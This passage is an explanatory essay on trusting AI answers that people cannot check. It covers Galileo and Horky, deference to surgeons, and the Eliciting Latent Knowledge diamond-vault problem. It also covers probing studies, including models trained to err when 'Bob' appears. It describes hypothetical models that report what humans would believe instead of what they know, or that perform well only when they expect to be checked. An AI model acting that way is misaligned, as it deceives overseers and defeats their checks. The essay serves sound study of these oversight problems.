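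The best reply is that people know more about a system than its track record. In 1610, Galileo reported seeing moons around Jupiter through his telescope. People could test the telescope on distant towers but could not travel to Jupiter, and the critic Martin Horky said that it worked wonderfully on Earth but gave false images of the sky. No number of tests on towers could have refuted this. But lenses bend light from a planet the same way they bend light from a tower, so there was little reason to take Horky's hypothesis seriously.

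People might trust a model in the same way if they found that it weighed evidence by the same internal process for its reliable answers and for the answers they could not check. Suppose researchers found this, and the finding was nine times as likely if the model was reliable everywhere as if it was not. The odds that the model was reliable everywhere would then rise from 2:1 to 18:1, a probability of about 95 per cent.

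This reply is convincing for closely related subjects. A model that correctly dates charters from one abbey can probably date those from the next, even if no laboratory can test them. The reply is much less convincing for ethics, because a good reasoner can reason validly from bad moral premises, so finding a shared mechanism for reasoning would not show that the premises were right.

People also defer to human experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Few patients can judge a surgeon's reasons for an operation, but other surgeons can, and they train newcomers, compare results and report incompetent colleagues. The patient relies on this checking as well as on the surgeon's record. Mochizuki's reputation persuaded many mathematicians that his proof was sound until some of them examined it. If no human could follow a machine's reasoning, only other machines could examine it, and they might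 have learned the same mistakes from the same data.

Many people would be reluctant to defer about ethics even to a wise friend. Someone who gives up meat only because a friend calls it wrong, without understanding why, may be doing the right thing, but she seems to be missing something. Moral experts are also hard to identify when people don't agree on how to test moral expertise.

Researchers can at least test a model on questions that it would expect nobody to check, such as what is in private letters that an archive will unseal next year. A model that performs well only when it expects a check should do badly on these questions. But this method works only for questions that people will eventually be able to answer. It is hard to think of any record that would settle, for example, whether a perfect copy of a person is the same person.

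### The diamond and the camera

A machine might also work out the truth and report something else. In December 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined a diamond in a vault, and an AI system that predicts what the vault's camera will show:

1. To predict well, the system has to keep track of what happens in the vault.
2. A thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, so a person watching the screen notices nothing.
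3. The system's activations may nevertheless represent the theft.
4. The developers train a "reporter", a program that reads the activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They reward it for correct answers in cases where they know the truth.

The reporter could learn to translate what the system has worked out, or it could learn to predict what a person would believe after looking at the screen. The developers know the truth in the training cases, so both kinds of reporter give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only when people would be fooled, which is when the developers need the reporter. The developers therefore can't tell from a good training record which kind they have built.

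Christiano and colleagues also considered a system that does not represent diamonds as people do. Someone would then have to decide which of its internal states count as "the diamond is still there". If the system relied on an alien concept, people might have no good question to ask about it.

Later researchers made some progress on easier versions of this problem. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) used no human labels, so their method was not directly trained to copy human opinions. They turned each question into two opposite statements and searched the model's activations for a property that behaved like truth. For example, if "Paris is in France" got a probability of 0.9, "Paris is not in France" had to get about 0.1. On average, the method was a few percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

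But properties other than truth also behave like this. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that the same method could pick out the opinion of a character mentioned in the text. The property "what a person would believe" would often pass the same test, since people tend to reject the opposite of what they accept.

Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) built an artificial version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They then trained probes on the models' activations from the Alice prompts. On the Bob prompts, the best probes still recovered much of the truth, although the models' answers were wrong. Training for natural language autoencoders, a more recent method, also doesn't reward a text for pleasing its readers.

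These methods are encouraging, but the researchers needed to know the correct answers already to tell that the probes worked. If people used a probe on a question that only the machine could answer, they would be trusting the probe because of its record on questions they could check.

Even a perfect reporter of the machine's beliefs would not show whether those beliefs were true. Evans-Pritchard's informants sincerely told him what they believed about the poison oracle, but he still had to decide whether a poison could answer questions.
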